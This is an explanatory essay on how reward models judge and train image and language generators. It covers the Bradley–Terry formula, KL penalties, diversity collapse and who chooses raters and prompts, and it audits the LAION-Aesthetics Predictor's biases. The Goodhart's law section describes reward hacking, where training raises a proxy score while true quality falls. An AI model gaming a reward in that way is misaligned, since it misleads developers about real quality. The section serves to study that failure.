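# Who sets the criteria when reward models both judge and train generative models

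## How a reward model becomes both judge and target

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a generative model's output, such as a picture or a paragraph, and returns a number meant to predict how well people would like that output. Developers build reward models from preference data, which are records of which outputs people chose. They use the scores to judge and compare outputs or whole systems, and also as an optimisation target, the number that training tries to raise. When a score is used as a target, whoever picked the raters and wrote their instructions also influences what the generator makes.

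A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Most start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce many pictures, some more likely than others. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) followed a 40-step noise-removal process and found that their reward model could not reliably tell good pictures from bad ones until about step 30.

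A language model produces text by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "funky", which a model may split into "fun" and "ky". Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of a whole reply, so here too each prompt has a distribution of possible outputs. The theory of reward models needs only this distribution and a number for each output in it.

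Initial training teaches a generator to imitate its data, which is not the same as producing what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers called next-word prediction only a proxy for what they wanted their models to do. They used a reward model to train their InstructGPT models to produce output closer to what people wanted, an early success of training on human preferences.

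### From choices to a score

Raters, the people whose judgements become preference data, mostly compare outputs instead of grading them. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. To make the reward model, OpenAI removed the last layer of a language model and trained the rest to output a single number instead of the next word.

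The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%. A 2-point lead raises that to 88%, and a 3-point lead to 95%. Adding the same number, such as five, to every score doesn't change these chances. OpenAI was therefore free to shift its scores, and it did so to make the replies its own raters had written average zero.

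Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. For each recorded choice, the current scores imply a probability that the rater would choose as they did. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the average logarithm of that probability across the data. If raters picked A over B 60 times in 100, the best-fitting score for A exceeds the score for B by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.405.

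That number is the same whether 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B, or all 100 are nearly indifferent and lean slightly towards A. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses a set of chat preferences in which raters disagree 37% of the time, and notes that much of this disagreement is probably random noise rather than differences in taste.

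The gap also doesn't show why people chose one picture over the other. Two pictures made for the same prompt often differ at once in style, visible flaws and whether they show what the prompt asked for, so a reward model can predict votes fairly well from looks alone. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked this by comparing HPSv3, a reward model for images, with the general vision-language model it was built from. After training on preferences, HPSv3 predicted human choices about 10 percentage points better than the original model but did 16.6 points worse on Winoground, a test of matching captions to pictures.

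### One score, several jobs

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls reward models "inherently non-neutral value functions" and lists the places where image developers use them. One use is filtering, in which developers score a pool of images and keep those above a cut-off. Someone has to choose both the score and the cut-off, and a generator that trains on the images kept is not trained on the rest.

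Reward models are also used to rank systems, by averaging the score over many outputs from each. This is much cheaper than asking people. Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image models with their score and got exactly the same order as human judges, although the judges were the paper's own authors. OpenAI used its score to pick which version of a model to keep and to settle a contest between two of the researchers. Each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put in front of an older model's prompts, and the text with the highest score won.

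In best-of-n selection, the generator makes n outputs for one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues, for example, showed pictures that had the top score out of 64. This selection changes the mix of pictures people see without changing the generator.

Training goes further and changes the generator. The standard objective is to maximise

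expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

Expected reward is the average score of the model's outputs. KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from where it started. It is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new probability and its old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The factor β sets how heavily the model is penalised for moving, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. OpenAI applied it at every token to keep the model from over-optimising the score. When Xu and colleagues trained an image generator on their score, they mixed in some of its original training instead of using a KL penalty.

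Using the same score to train a generator and to grade it causes problems. *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) describes a run trained and tested on a single score, HPS-v2.1, as a way to find the upper limit of improvement. Its main experiment trains on two scores and adds tests with reward models not used in training. A judge kept out of training in this way, whether human or model, is a held-out evaluator. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) likewise reserves three image scores as independent metrics. All three are independent of the training run, but two of them, ImageReward and PickScore, are themselves reward models built from people's choices between generated images, so a bias common to such data would go unnoticed.

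### A 60/40 split, as judge and as target

Suppose raters compare pictures in two styles, and 60% prefer the glossy style and 40% the grainy one. A reward model that has learned this perfectly scores the glossy style 0.405 higher. When the model is used as a judge, the Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap back into the raters' 60/40 split.

As a target it behaves differently. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each output, with the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, and set the result to zero. That gives

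log(new probability) = log(starting probability) + reward/β + a constant

so the new probability is proportional to the starting probability times e^(reward/β). With two styles the constant drops out, and what remains is a rule for the odds:

new odds = starting odds × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

The damage comes from the exponent, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and turns 1.5 into about 58. The table gives the glossy style's share of the output for a generator that starts with an even split between styles, and for one that starts with only 20% glossy pictures.

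| Penalty | Glossy share, even start | Glossy share, 20% start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 60% | 27% |
| β = 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| β = 0.1 | 98% | 94% |
| no penalty | 100% | 100% |

Xiao and colleagues point out that the raters' split survives when the penalty weight β is 1 and the model starts with equal probability on each answer. At that β, any other starting distribution distorts the split. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β for language models between 0.01 and 0.1, and calculate that β = 0.1 turns an 80/20 split into 99.9999% for the majority. With no penalty, a majority of any size removes the minority's choice completely. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, 51% against 49% is enough.

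Best-of-n has much the same effect without any training. If the generator produces glossy and grainy pictures equally often, and every glossy picture gets the same score, higher than that of any grainy one, best-of-n returns a grainy picture only when all n are grainy. Best-of-4 therefore returns a glossy picture 94% of the time, and best-of-10 99.9% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats β and n as two ways to control the strength of optimisation.

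β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports β = 0.01 for training an image generator and 0.02 for image editing, but the reward there is a yes-or-no verdict from an AI judge, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.405 does not carry over to it. Real training runs also stop before they reach the optimum. Xiao and colleagues grant that stopping early weakens the effect, but it does not change where training is heading.

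Researchers disagree about what causes diversity collapse, the narrowing of a generator's outputs during optimisation. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The bottom row of the table supports the second explanation, since the minority style disappears fastest when there is no penalty. But Slocum and colleagues' objection is specifically that a single β controls both how closely the model keeps to its starting point and how varied its outputs are. They would rather set the two separately.

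They also concede that if the 40% were mostly mistakes and arbitrary choices, sharpening 60/40 into 98/2 cleans up errors, much as a majority vote would. But if the 40% came from people who like grain, sharpening erases their preference. The reward model's scores cannot distinguish the two cases, because the gap is 0.405 in both.

### Goodhart's law

The reward model in that example represented its raters exactly, and optimisation still changed the result. Real reward models make mistakes, so they are also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A reward model's score is a proxy objective, something measurable that stands in for the quality people care about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the difference between the score and that quality the proxy gap, and notes that early in training a high score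 tends to go with real quality. The proxy fails later, on kinds of output that were rare in the preference data.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example in which a generator makes three outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. The rare output has a lot of that feature, so the scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common outputs correctly but gives the worst output the highest score.

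Putting those numbers through the KL-penalised formula gives the following averages.

| Strength of optimisation | Average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before training | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because it shifts the generator from the middling output to the good one. Under strong optimisation, the generator finds the 2% output and produces almost nothing else. The score rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress. Raising the score through features that do not make the output better is called reward hacking.

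The same rise and fall occurs outside toy cases. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it in 2023 both when they trained against an imperfect reward model and when they used best-of-n. The book recommends testing the final system on held-out human judgements. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained an image generator on a preference score alone, and the score kept rising after quality had levelled off and begun to fall.

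Some proxies are still useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises theoretical results in which the effect of optimising a proxy score depends on extreme cases. If exceptionally good outputs are more common than exceptionally large errors in the score, optimising it keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Developers can learn little about these extremes from ordinary outputs.

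### Where someone sets the criteria

The calculation that turns raters' preferences into a reward is the same whoever the raters are. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists three groups that influenced the preferences used to train OpenAI's models. They are the raters, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia; the OpenAI researchers, who wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about hard cases in a shared chat room; and the customers whose prompts were used. The paper does not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

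Abdel Magid and colleagues make a similar list of the places where bias can enter a reward model, and add the generators that supply the images and the design of the reward model itself. More choices follow once the score exists. Altogether, somebody decides what counts as good at seven points:

1. The prompts. Raters can judge only what somebody asked for. OpenAI's prompts were over 96% English, and most came from customers whom it had admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ban and colleagues work partly for the company behind Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between pairs of AI outputs. They took their prompts for training generators from those visitors, but threw out the ones that were not in English, along with vague one-liners and prompts about obscure named people or things.

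2. The candidate outputs. A style that none of the candidates has cannot win a vote. Xu and colleagues took four to nine images per prompt from an existing collection, DiffusionDB, whereas the Arena votes cover more than 100 image models.

3. The raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test, and one of the things it looked at was how often they agreed with the researchers. Xu and colleagues recruited through a data annotation company. On Arena the raters are whoever turns up to vote, less those whom Ban and colleagues filtered out as careless.

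4. The instructions. When a picture follows the prompt but looks worse, the rater needs to know which counts for more, and Xu and colleagues gave their annotators a document that laid down such trade-offs. OpenAI changed its priorities between stages. Helpfulness came first in the training data, while in the final evaluations raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so the target and the judge followed different criteria.

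5. The aggregation rule. Fitting one Bradley–Terry score to everybody's choices yields a general preference, a single scale for what people on average like. Other rules can give particular groups more say. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money, and on those comparisons no disagreement could show up at all.

6. The weights. Developers often add several scores together, and then somebody decides how much each one counts. Ban and colleagues combined a preference score with a score for requested content and another for the absence of unwanted additions, and gave all three a weight of one. Equal weights are a decision too. So is the value of β, which sets how much of the starting model survives.

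7. The score to optimise, and the judge that says when to stop. Ban and colleagues trained on a score built from about 5 million Arena votes, chose the best version of each model by the verdicts of another company's AI model, and then entered the results on Arena's own leaderboard, where one of them gained 69 points over the model it started from. The votes in that last test were new and blind. They came from the same site as the votes behind the training score, though, so the gain is good evidence about the taste of Arena's visitors and weaker evidence about anybody else's.

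## The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and the taste of its makers

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor is a small reward model that estimates how people would rate a picture from 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, announced the version in common use in August 2022. The year before, he had founded LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets for AI. He chose the predictor's rating data, design and weights himself, and other developers used its scores to filter training images and to grade and train image generators. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how he built the predictor and measures which pictures it scores highly.

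### How a picture gets its score

The predictor works on the output of CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, or embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up with similar lists. Here the list has 768 numbers. A later copy of the code, *aesthetic scorer*, passes them through five layers, the last of which gives a single number. Each layer only takes weighted sums, with no non-linear step in between, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The five layers therefore reduce to

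score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

where the x's are the picture's CLIP numbers, and training sets the w's and b.

The predictor applies the same weights to a wolf, a cathedral and an abstract painting. It can penalize blur in a portrait and reward it in a racing photograph only if CLIP's numbers already separate the two cases. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a cat scores well even if the user asked for a dog. Clark, Vicol and colleagues note in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) that HPSv2, a later preference score, does take the prompt into account.

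Schuhmann fitted the weights to ratings rather than to choices between pairs, so the predictor does not use the Bradley–Terry model. Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and recorded ratings, which makes the best prediction an average rating. The documentation copied in Hugging Face's *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor* likewise describes the score as how much people like an image on average.

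In *LAION-Aesthetics*, Schuhmann (2022) reports that he also tried networks with non-linear steps. Some of them predicted the raters' scores slightly better than the linear model did, but he kept the linear model because its ranking of LAION's images looked best to him.

### Filter, judge and target

LAION built the predictor as a filter. Its largest dataset, LAION-5B, pairs nearly six billion web images with the text that websites attached to them, 2.37 billion of them with English captions. Schuhmann scored the English part and published subsets at several cut-offs: 1.2 billion images at 4.5 or above, 600 million at 5, 12 million at 6 and 625,000 at 6.5. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an early open text-to-image model, trained its first version on the subset scoring 5 or above, which leaves out three-quarters of the English-captioned images.

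LAION had already endorsed 5 as a cutoff with an earlier predictor, which it trained on only 4,000 rated pictures. Based on samples, LAION judged images scoring above 5 to be good material for training generators and those below 5 to be of limited use. But a score of 5 doesn't mean the same thing in both predictors. The earlier one scored about 43% of the English-captioned images above 5, and the later one about 25%.

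Researchers also use the score to grade generators. Taylor and colleagues cite work by Ding and colleagues that defines "generation aesthetics" as the percentage of a model's images scoring above 6.5. Anyone can add the predictor to an evaluation with IQA-PyTorch's *pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* module.

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator to score higher on the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Their method, DDPO, treats each step of noise removal as a decision. In each round, the generator makes 256 pictures, the predictor scores the finished ones, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely and those that led to low scores less likely. The researchers started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used 45 common animals as prompts. After 20,000 scored pictures, the average score for "wolf" had risen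 from 5.95 to 6.63.

During training, the generator shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings, although no prompt had asked for a drawing. The higher scores carried over to animals outside the 45 and, less strongly, to everyday objects such as toasters and chairs. Black and colleagues checked the saved versions by hand and took their sample pictures from the last one before the images began to deteriorate, rather than relying on a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

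Clark and colleagues used the same 45 prompts with a faster method, which calculates directly how each change to the generator would change the score. The pictures improved at first, then became near-copies of one another. Randomly switching off as much as 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent this. Clark and colleagues also report that the original DDPO results on this score came from a buggy implementation, so the change in style is firmer evidence than the exact numbers.

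These experiments are somewhat circular. Stable Diffusion had learned from images that passed Schuhmann's filter, and DDPO then trained it on the score that filter used, so the same raters' tastes influenced the generator twice.

### Where the ratings came from

To find out whose tastes these were, Taylor and colleagues did what they call a trace ethnography, a study of how people worked based on the documents they left behind. They used the announcement, the code, the dataset pages, an academic paper and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains his choices. The video doesn't appear in searches, and they found it through an old message on LAION's chat server.

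The ratings come from three datasets. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin assembled AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) in 2012 from dpchallenge.com, an English-language site for photography contests. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected the 2022 dataset Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) with a chat bot that let volunteers generate and rate images. For LAION-Logos, LAION volunteers rated web images such as logos so that the predictor would handle lettering better.

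| Dataset | Images | Raters | Mean ratings per image | Share of training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA | 255,530 | contest site members | 210.1 | 60% |
| SAC | 146,372 | 294 | 1.2 | 34% |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 18 | 1.48 | 6% |

Taylor and colleagues' counts don't always match the makers' own. Schuhmann gives 15,000 images for LAION-Logos. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, gives more than 238,000 images for SAC but only about 176,000 ratings, which fits the table if many images never got a rating.

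Multiplying images by ratings per image gives about 54 million votes, 99.6% of them from AVA. But the predictor learned from one average per image, so a SAC picture with one vote counts as much as an AVA photograph with 210. On average, a SAC vote therefore has about 175 times the influence of an AVA vote. Taylor and colleagues found that the 50 most active SAC volunteers gave 87.4% of its ratings. If their ratings were spread evenly over the images, those 50 people supplied roughly 30% of what the predictor learned from.

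Schuhmann says in the video that he included each dataset once because that suited his "subjective taste". Treating the datasets equally gave their raters very unequal weight.

Pressman warns in his documentation that his raters were mostly Western and educated, that many were AI developers or enthusiasts, and that their taste would lean towards "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Nobody recorded who the 18 LAION-Logos raters were, but Taylor and colleagues expect that they resembled Pressman's volunteers. They also infer that AVA's raters were mostly Western, based on the site's language and its dates, 2002 to 2012, when less than a third of the world's population was online. This inference is plausible, but it isn't based on a survey of the site's voters.

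Some of this history got lost as the predictor spread. Black and colleagues describe it as trained on 176,000 human ratings, which is the figure for SAC alone. A reader of that description would think the raters were all AI enthusiasts and wouldn't know that photographers rated 60% of the training images.

### What the average measures

Schuhmann describes the predictor as estimating how people answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" That description fits SAC and LAION-Logos, whose raters judged each picture on its own. Voters on dpchallenge.com instead scored entries in contests with themes such as skyscapes, so each score was relative to the other entries, and the averages decided who won prizes.

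Contest scores are comparable only within a theme. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin found that contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, drew lower scores overall. Suppose the average entry gets 5.0 in a contest on fear and 5.8 in one on skies. A photograph half a point above average would then get 5.5 in the first and 6.3 in the second. CLIP's numbers contain a lot of information about what a picture shows, so the predictor can reduce its error by learning that skies score higher than frightening things. Its scores then partly reflect a preference for certain subjects, although the voters were comparing entries within a contest. Subtracting each contest's average before training would have removed much of this effect.

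Averaging also hides disagreement among voters. If half of them give a picture 9 and half give it 3, it averages 6 and fails a cut-off of 6.5, while a picture that everyone finds fairly pleasant passes with an average of 6.6. AVA's makers kept the full distribution of votes for this reason, and found that the pictures voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional, for example in photographic technique. *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* (Murray and Gordo, 2017) later argued that the full distribution holds richer and more precise information than the mean. Schuhmann trained the predictor only on the mean. Most pictures in SAC and LAION-Logos had a single rating, so there was no disagreement to record.

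### What scores highly

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor's scores on three collections. They looked mainly at which pictures score 6.5 or higher, because computer-vision researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the threshold for high quality and often train on the images above it. This cut-off is far stricter than the 5 used for Stable Diffusion.

The first collection was LAION's own set of 1.2 billion images scoring 4.5 or more. Here the researchers searched the captions for words about identity and calculated the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, between each word and a score of at least 6.5:

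PMI = log(share of 6.5+ captions with the word / share of all captions with the word)

Zero means the word is as common among the top images as elsewhere, and a negative value means it is rarer. "Woman" and "women" had the highest PMI of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 captions above the cut-off. Captions that mentioned men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to score above the cut-off, while those that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely. "Gay" or "gays" appeared in 102 of the top captions, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none.

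These numbers describe captions, which are an imperfect guide to who is in a picture. The terms for "white" and "Latino" have the same PMI, −0.95, so they appear among the top images at about 40% or 50% of the expected rate, depending on the base of the logarithm. But the terms for "white" match 9,617 captions, including some about white flowers and white walls, while those for "Latino" match only 26. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions often don't mention that a person is white. More of the top images also come from sites where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. If captions there mention women more often, some of the effect comes from the sites.

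Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 177 scored 6.5 or higher. That is 0.07%, nearly three times the rate for LAION's English-captioned web images. The 177 included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Hokusai had the most images, with 32, followed by Hiroshige, with 23. No work from the departments of African, ancient American and Oceanian, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art scored 6.5 or higher.

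So few images passed overall that a small department's zero can be weak evidence. The lower cut-off of 6 is more informative because 3,284 images reached it.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Share at 6 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
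| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

The department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania had no images scoring 6 or above, though at the average rate it would have had about 80. In 15 of the museum's 19 departments, the median score is below Stable Diffusion's cut-off of 5.

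The third collection was WikiArt, with 81,444 images of mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection and 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.5. Of the 10,733 works in the realist style, 634 scored that high, compared with 12 of the 2,235 cubist works.

The differences between artists are even larger. Édouard Cortès painted French city scenes, and 208 of his 214 pictures score 6.5 or above. So do 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, another cityscape painter. Only one of Picasso's 762 pictures scores that high, and none of Dalí's or Warhol's do.

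Cortès and Blanchard may account for much of the cityscape result. If all their pictures carry that label, they supply 376 of the 539 cityscapes that passed, and without them the pass rate drops from about 12% to about 4%, roughly the rate for landscapes. Picasso's low count also matters less at Stable Diffusion's cut-off. His median score is 5.51 and Dalí's is 5.17, so most of their pictures would have stayed in.

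### Did the raters cause it?

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial", a "realist" and a "male" gaze, which they connect with the Western photographers, the AI enthusiasts and Schuhmann. They say only that the abundance of photographs "may explain" the high scores for realism, but they state outright that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. The documents show that he chose the model and the data mix by eye, but not how different the scores would have been if someone else had chosen.

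The museum results could reflect the type of work as well as the culture it came from. European sculpture and decorative art scores about as low as African, ancient American and Oceanian art, and Greek and Roman art scores lowest of all. These departments hold mostly objects, and photographs of vases and statues look very different from contest landscapes. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's tendency to score flat, figurative pictures higher may explain part of the gap. Isolating the effect of culture would require comparing similar works, such as Persian miniatures and European paintings of the same size and subject.

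The high scores for Hokusai and Hiroshige don't easily fit a simple account based on Western taste. Taylor and colleagues answer that Western artists have long been fascinated by "eastern" aesthetics. They may well be right, but a theory that includes this fascination is hard to test, because both high and low scores for non-Western art would support it.

CLIP is another possible cause. The predictor can only use differences that CLIP's numbers capture, and those depend on the pictures and captions that OpenAI trained CLIP on. If CLIP gives most museum objects similar numbers, the predictor's weighted sum of those numbers will give them similar scores, whoever did the rating. The predictor's own training images could have much the same effect, because they include few sculptures or textiles and it has to extrapolate from photographs and AI images.

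Changing one part at a time could separate these explanations. New raters could score the same images while CLIP stays the same, or the old ratings could be used with a different image model. Some of this needs no new data, because camenduru hosts versions in *improved-aesthetic-predictor* that were trained on AVA and LAION-Logos without SAC, one linear and one with non-linear steps. Running the museum images through both would show how much Schuhmann's choice of a linear model mattered, and comparing the linear one with the released predictor would show the effect of the ratings from Pressman's volunteers.

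In the video, Schuhmann encourages others to improve the predictor by trying different designs, newer versions of CLIP and larger sets of ratings. He also asks for volunteers to redo the data preparation, because he can no longer find his code for it. LAION had not released a successor as of January 2026, when Taylor and colleagues were writing.

### More raters or more measures

Critics disagree about what should replace the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, objects that the ratings come from "a very select group of people" and wants a broader average that includes raters from the Global South, marginalised cultures and people who don't use computers. Taylor and colleagues think any single number for beauty will be deeply flawed, so they don't want a better universal score. *Position* (2025) accepts that an average taste exists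 as a statistical fact, but objects to models that impose it over what the user asked for.

Taylor and colleagues propose measures that describe a picture without ranking it. AVA's makers already grouped contests into 14 photographic styles, such as motion blur and long exposure, which is a start. With such measures, developers could state which styles a model favours, and artists could choose a model that suits them. Taylor and colleagues doubt that companies will want this, because they would find it harder to claim they have the best model when different models are best at different things. They also warn against assuming that every group gains from having more of its pictures in the training data, because artists may lose work to the resulting models and people can use the models to make sexual images of women without their consent.

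With descriptive measures, developers would still have to choose how much of each style to keep, but others could see that choice and argue with it.

The predictor seems to favour realistic subjects, but often in a painted style. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it is better understood as a measure of photorealism, but that doesn't fit all the evidence, including their own. In the Metropolitan Museum's collection, 1.5% of the images in European Paintings scored 6.5 or higher, against 0.2% of those in Photographs. DDPO raised the score by turning naturalistic animals into drawings. When Clark and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring prompt wording, they ended up with a "stunning beautiful oil painting" in golden light.

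## ImageReward, PickScore and HPS

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor scores a picture without using the prompt. In 2023 researchers published three scores that do use it, each trained on choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Xu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, built ImageReward. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset of that name and PickScore, which was trained on it. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor.

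Current training still builds on the 2023 work. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses PickScore as the reward for two versions of Stable Diffusion, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later release of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs. HPSv3 took nearly half of its 1.52 million training pairs from the three older datasets.

| | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
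| Prompts | 8,878 from DiffusionDB, chosen for variety | 37,523 by the raters themselves | about 108,000: DiffusionDB prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, and photo captions | HPSv2's prompts, Midjourney users' prompts, AI captions of web photos |
| Pictures | Stable Diffusion | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 9 generators (4 in training) and photographs | 16 generators and photographs |
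| Raters | staff of an annotation company | 4,375 web users | 57 contractors | crowd workers, plus Midjourney users |
| Checks | entrance test, inspectors review every annotation | login, bans for very fast clicking | entrance test, review of at least 10% of tasks | entrance test set by artists |
| Instructions | rate, then rank; fidelity and harmlessness usually come first | pick the one you prefer | rank; quality before match to prompt | pick the one you prefer, not on match to prompt alone |
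| Raters per training pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9–19 for new pairs |
| Comparisons | 136,892 | 583,747 | 798,090 | 1.17 million new, 1.52 million used |
| Ties | allowed, then dropped | half a win each | none | none; contested pairs dropped |
| Base model | BLIP | CLIP-H | CLIP-H | Qwen2-VL-7B |

BLIP and CLIP-H relate pictures to captions, and Qwen2-VL is a larger general model for pictures and text. Ma and colleagues show that the training formulas of the 2023 scores all reduce to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the scores differ mainly in their data and base models.

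### Prompts, pictures and raters

Prompts for image generators contain a lot of style words. Wu and colleagues found the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts and "artstation", a site for artists' portfolios, in 28.5%. They considered this unfair to generators that had never learned such words, so they had ChatGPT reduce each prompt to one plain sentence. A request for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, naming two artists, became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." The generators worked from the new sentence, so raters could not favor a picture for being the oil painting the user had asked for and had to choose between styles by their own taste.

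For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues wanted good photographs to compare with generated pictures. They planned to select these with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor but found that it had a "strong preference for oil painting", so they retrained a similar model on 20,000 newly annotated images. They used the new model to cut about five million web images to 58,000, which means that a learned score had already filtered the photographs that HPSv3's raters saw.

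Xu and colleagues measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers and with the other annotators, and rejected those with low agreement. They also took their test prompts from the annotators who agreed with the researchers most. The researchers' taste thus influenced both the labels and the test used to evaluate ImageReward.

Wu and colleagues were less strict about this. Applicants ranked 300 groups of pictures, and those who disagreed with the checkers could still be hired if they explained their choices well. The 57 people hired earned 20 to 25 yuan (roughly $3) an hour, and 50 of them were under about 35.

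All four papers call some of their raters experts or specialists, but these terms don't reliably indicate expertise. Wu et al. say theirs had no special training in art, and Kirstain et al. used friends and colleagues as their "human experts". Only HPSv3 used professional artists. Twenty of them labelled 600 pairs, and crowd workers had to match their choices on at least 16 out of 20 pairs to qualify.

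*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes HPSv2's data as 25,205 votes from a Discord server for Stable Diffusion users, but that description fits the first Human Preference Score.

### Instructions

ImageReward's annotators first categorized the prompt and flagged any problems with it. They then rated each picture from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match to the prompt, and fidelity, and ticked boxes for faults such as malformed bodies, blur, violence or "psychological discomfort". Finally, they ranked the pictures by dragging them into five slots, with at most two in each. Ranking nine pictures this way leaves at least four tied pairs, so it yields at most 32 comparisons instead of 36. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings.

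The instructions define fidelity as showing things in their proper form. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils rather than their hands. A surreal picture that breaks such rules on purpose could receive a low mark. So could a good horror picture, because the instructions class images that cause discomfort as harmful. Xu and colleagues also list "deviating from the average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles" among the problems of existing generators.

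When the criteria conflict, fidelity and harmlessness usually outrank match to the prompt, but a picture that clearly fits the text better and is only slightly worse in "truthfulness and harmlessness" should win. Truthfulness is an odd criterion for pictures of imaginary things. OpenAI used the same pair of words in its instructions for judging text, so Xu and colleagues probably adapted theirs from there.

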